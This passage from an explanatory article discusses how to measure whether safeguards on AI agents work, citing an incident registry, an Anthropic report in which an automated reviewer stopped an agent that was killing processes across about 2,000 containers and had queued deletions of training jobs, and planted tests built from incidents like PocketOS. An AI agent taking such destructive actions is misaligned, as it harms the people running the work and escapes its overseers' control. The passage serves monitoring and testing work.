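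The registry contains even less information about whether checkpoints work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that work are seldom reported. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in what the registry contains, but here they are cautioning against overuse of their own data. Anthropic has published a few reports of safeguards that worked. In one, its automated reviewer stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. Vendors choose which successes to describe, so these reports don't show how often safeguards work either.

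Incident reports are still a good source of planted tests, because each one shows that a particular failure can happen. After reading about PocketOS, for example, the developer could plant a request to delete a disk that staging and production share.

To measure rates, the shop has to use its own logs, which can include days when nothing went wrong. It should count the changes an agent makes or attempts separately from its reads. If an agent resembled the one Somarouthu describes, only about 310 of every 10,000 requests could change anything. One harmful change in 10,000 requests would be a rate of 0.01% overall, but the rate that matters to the shop would be one in 310.
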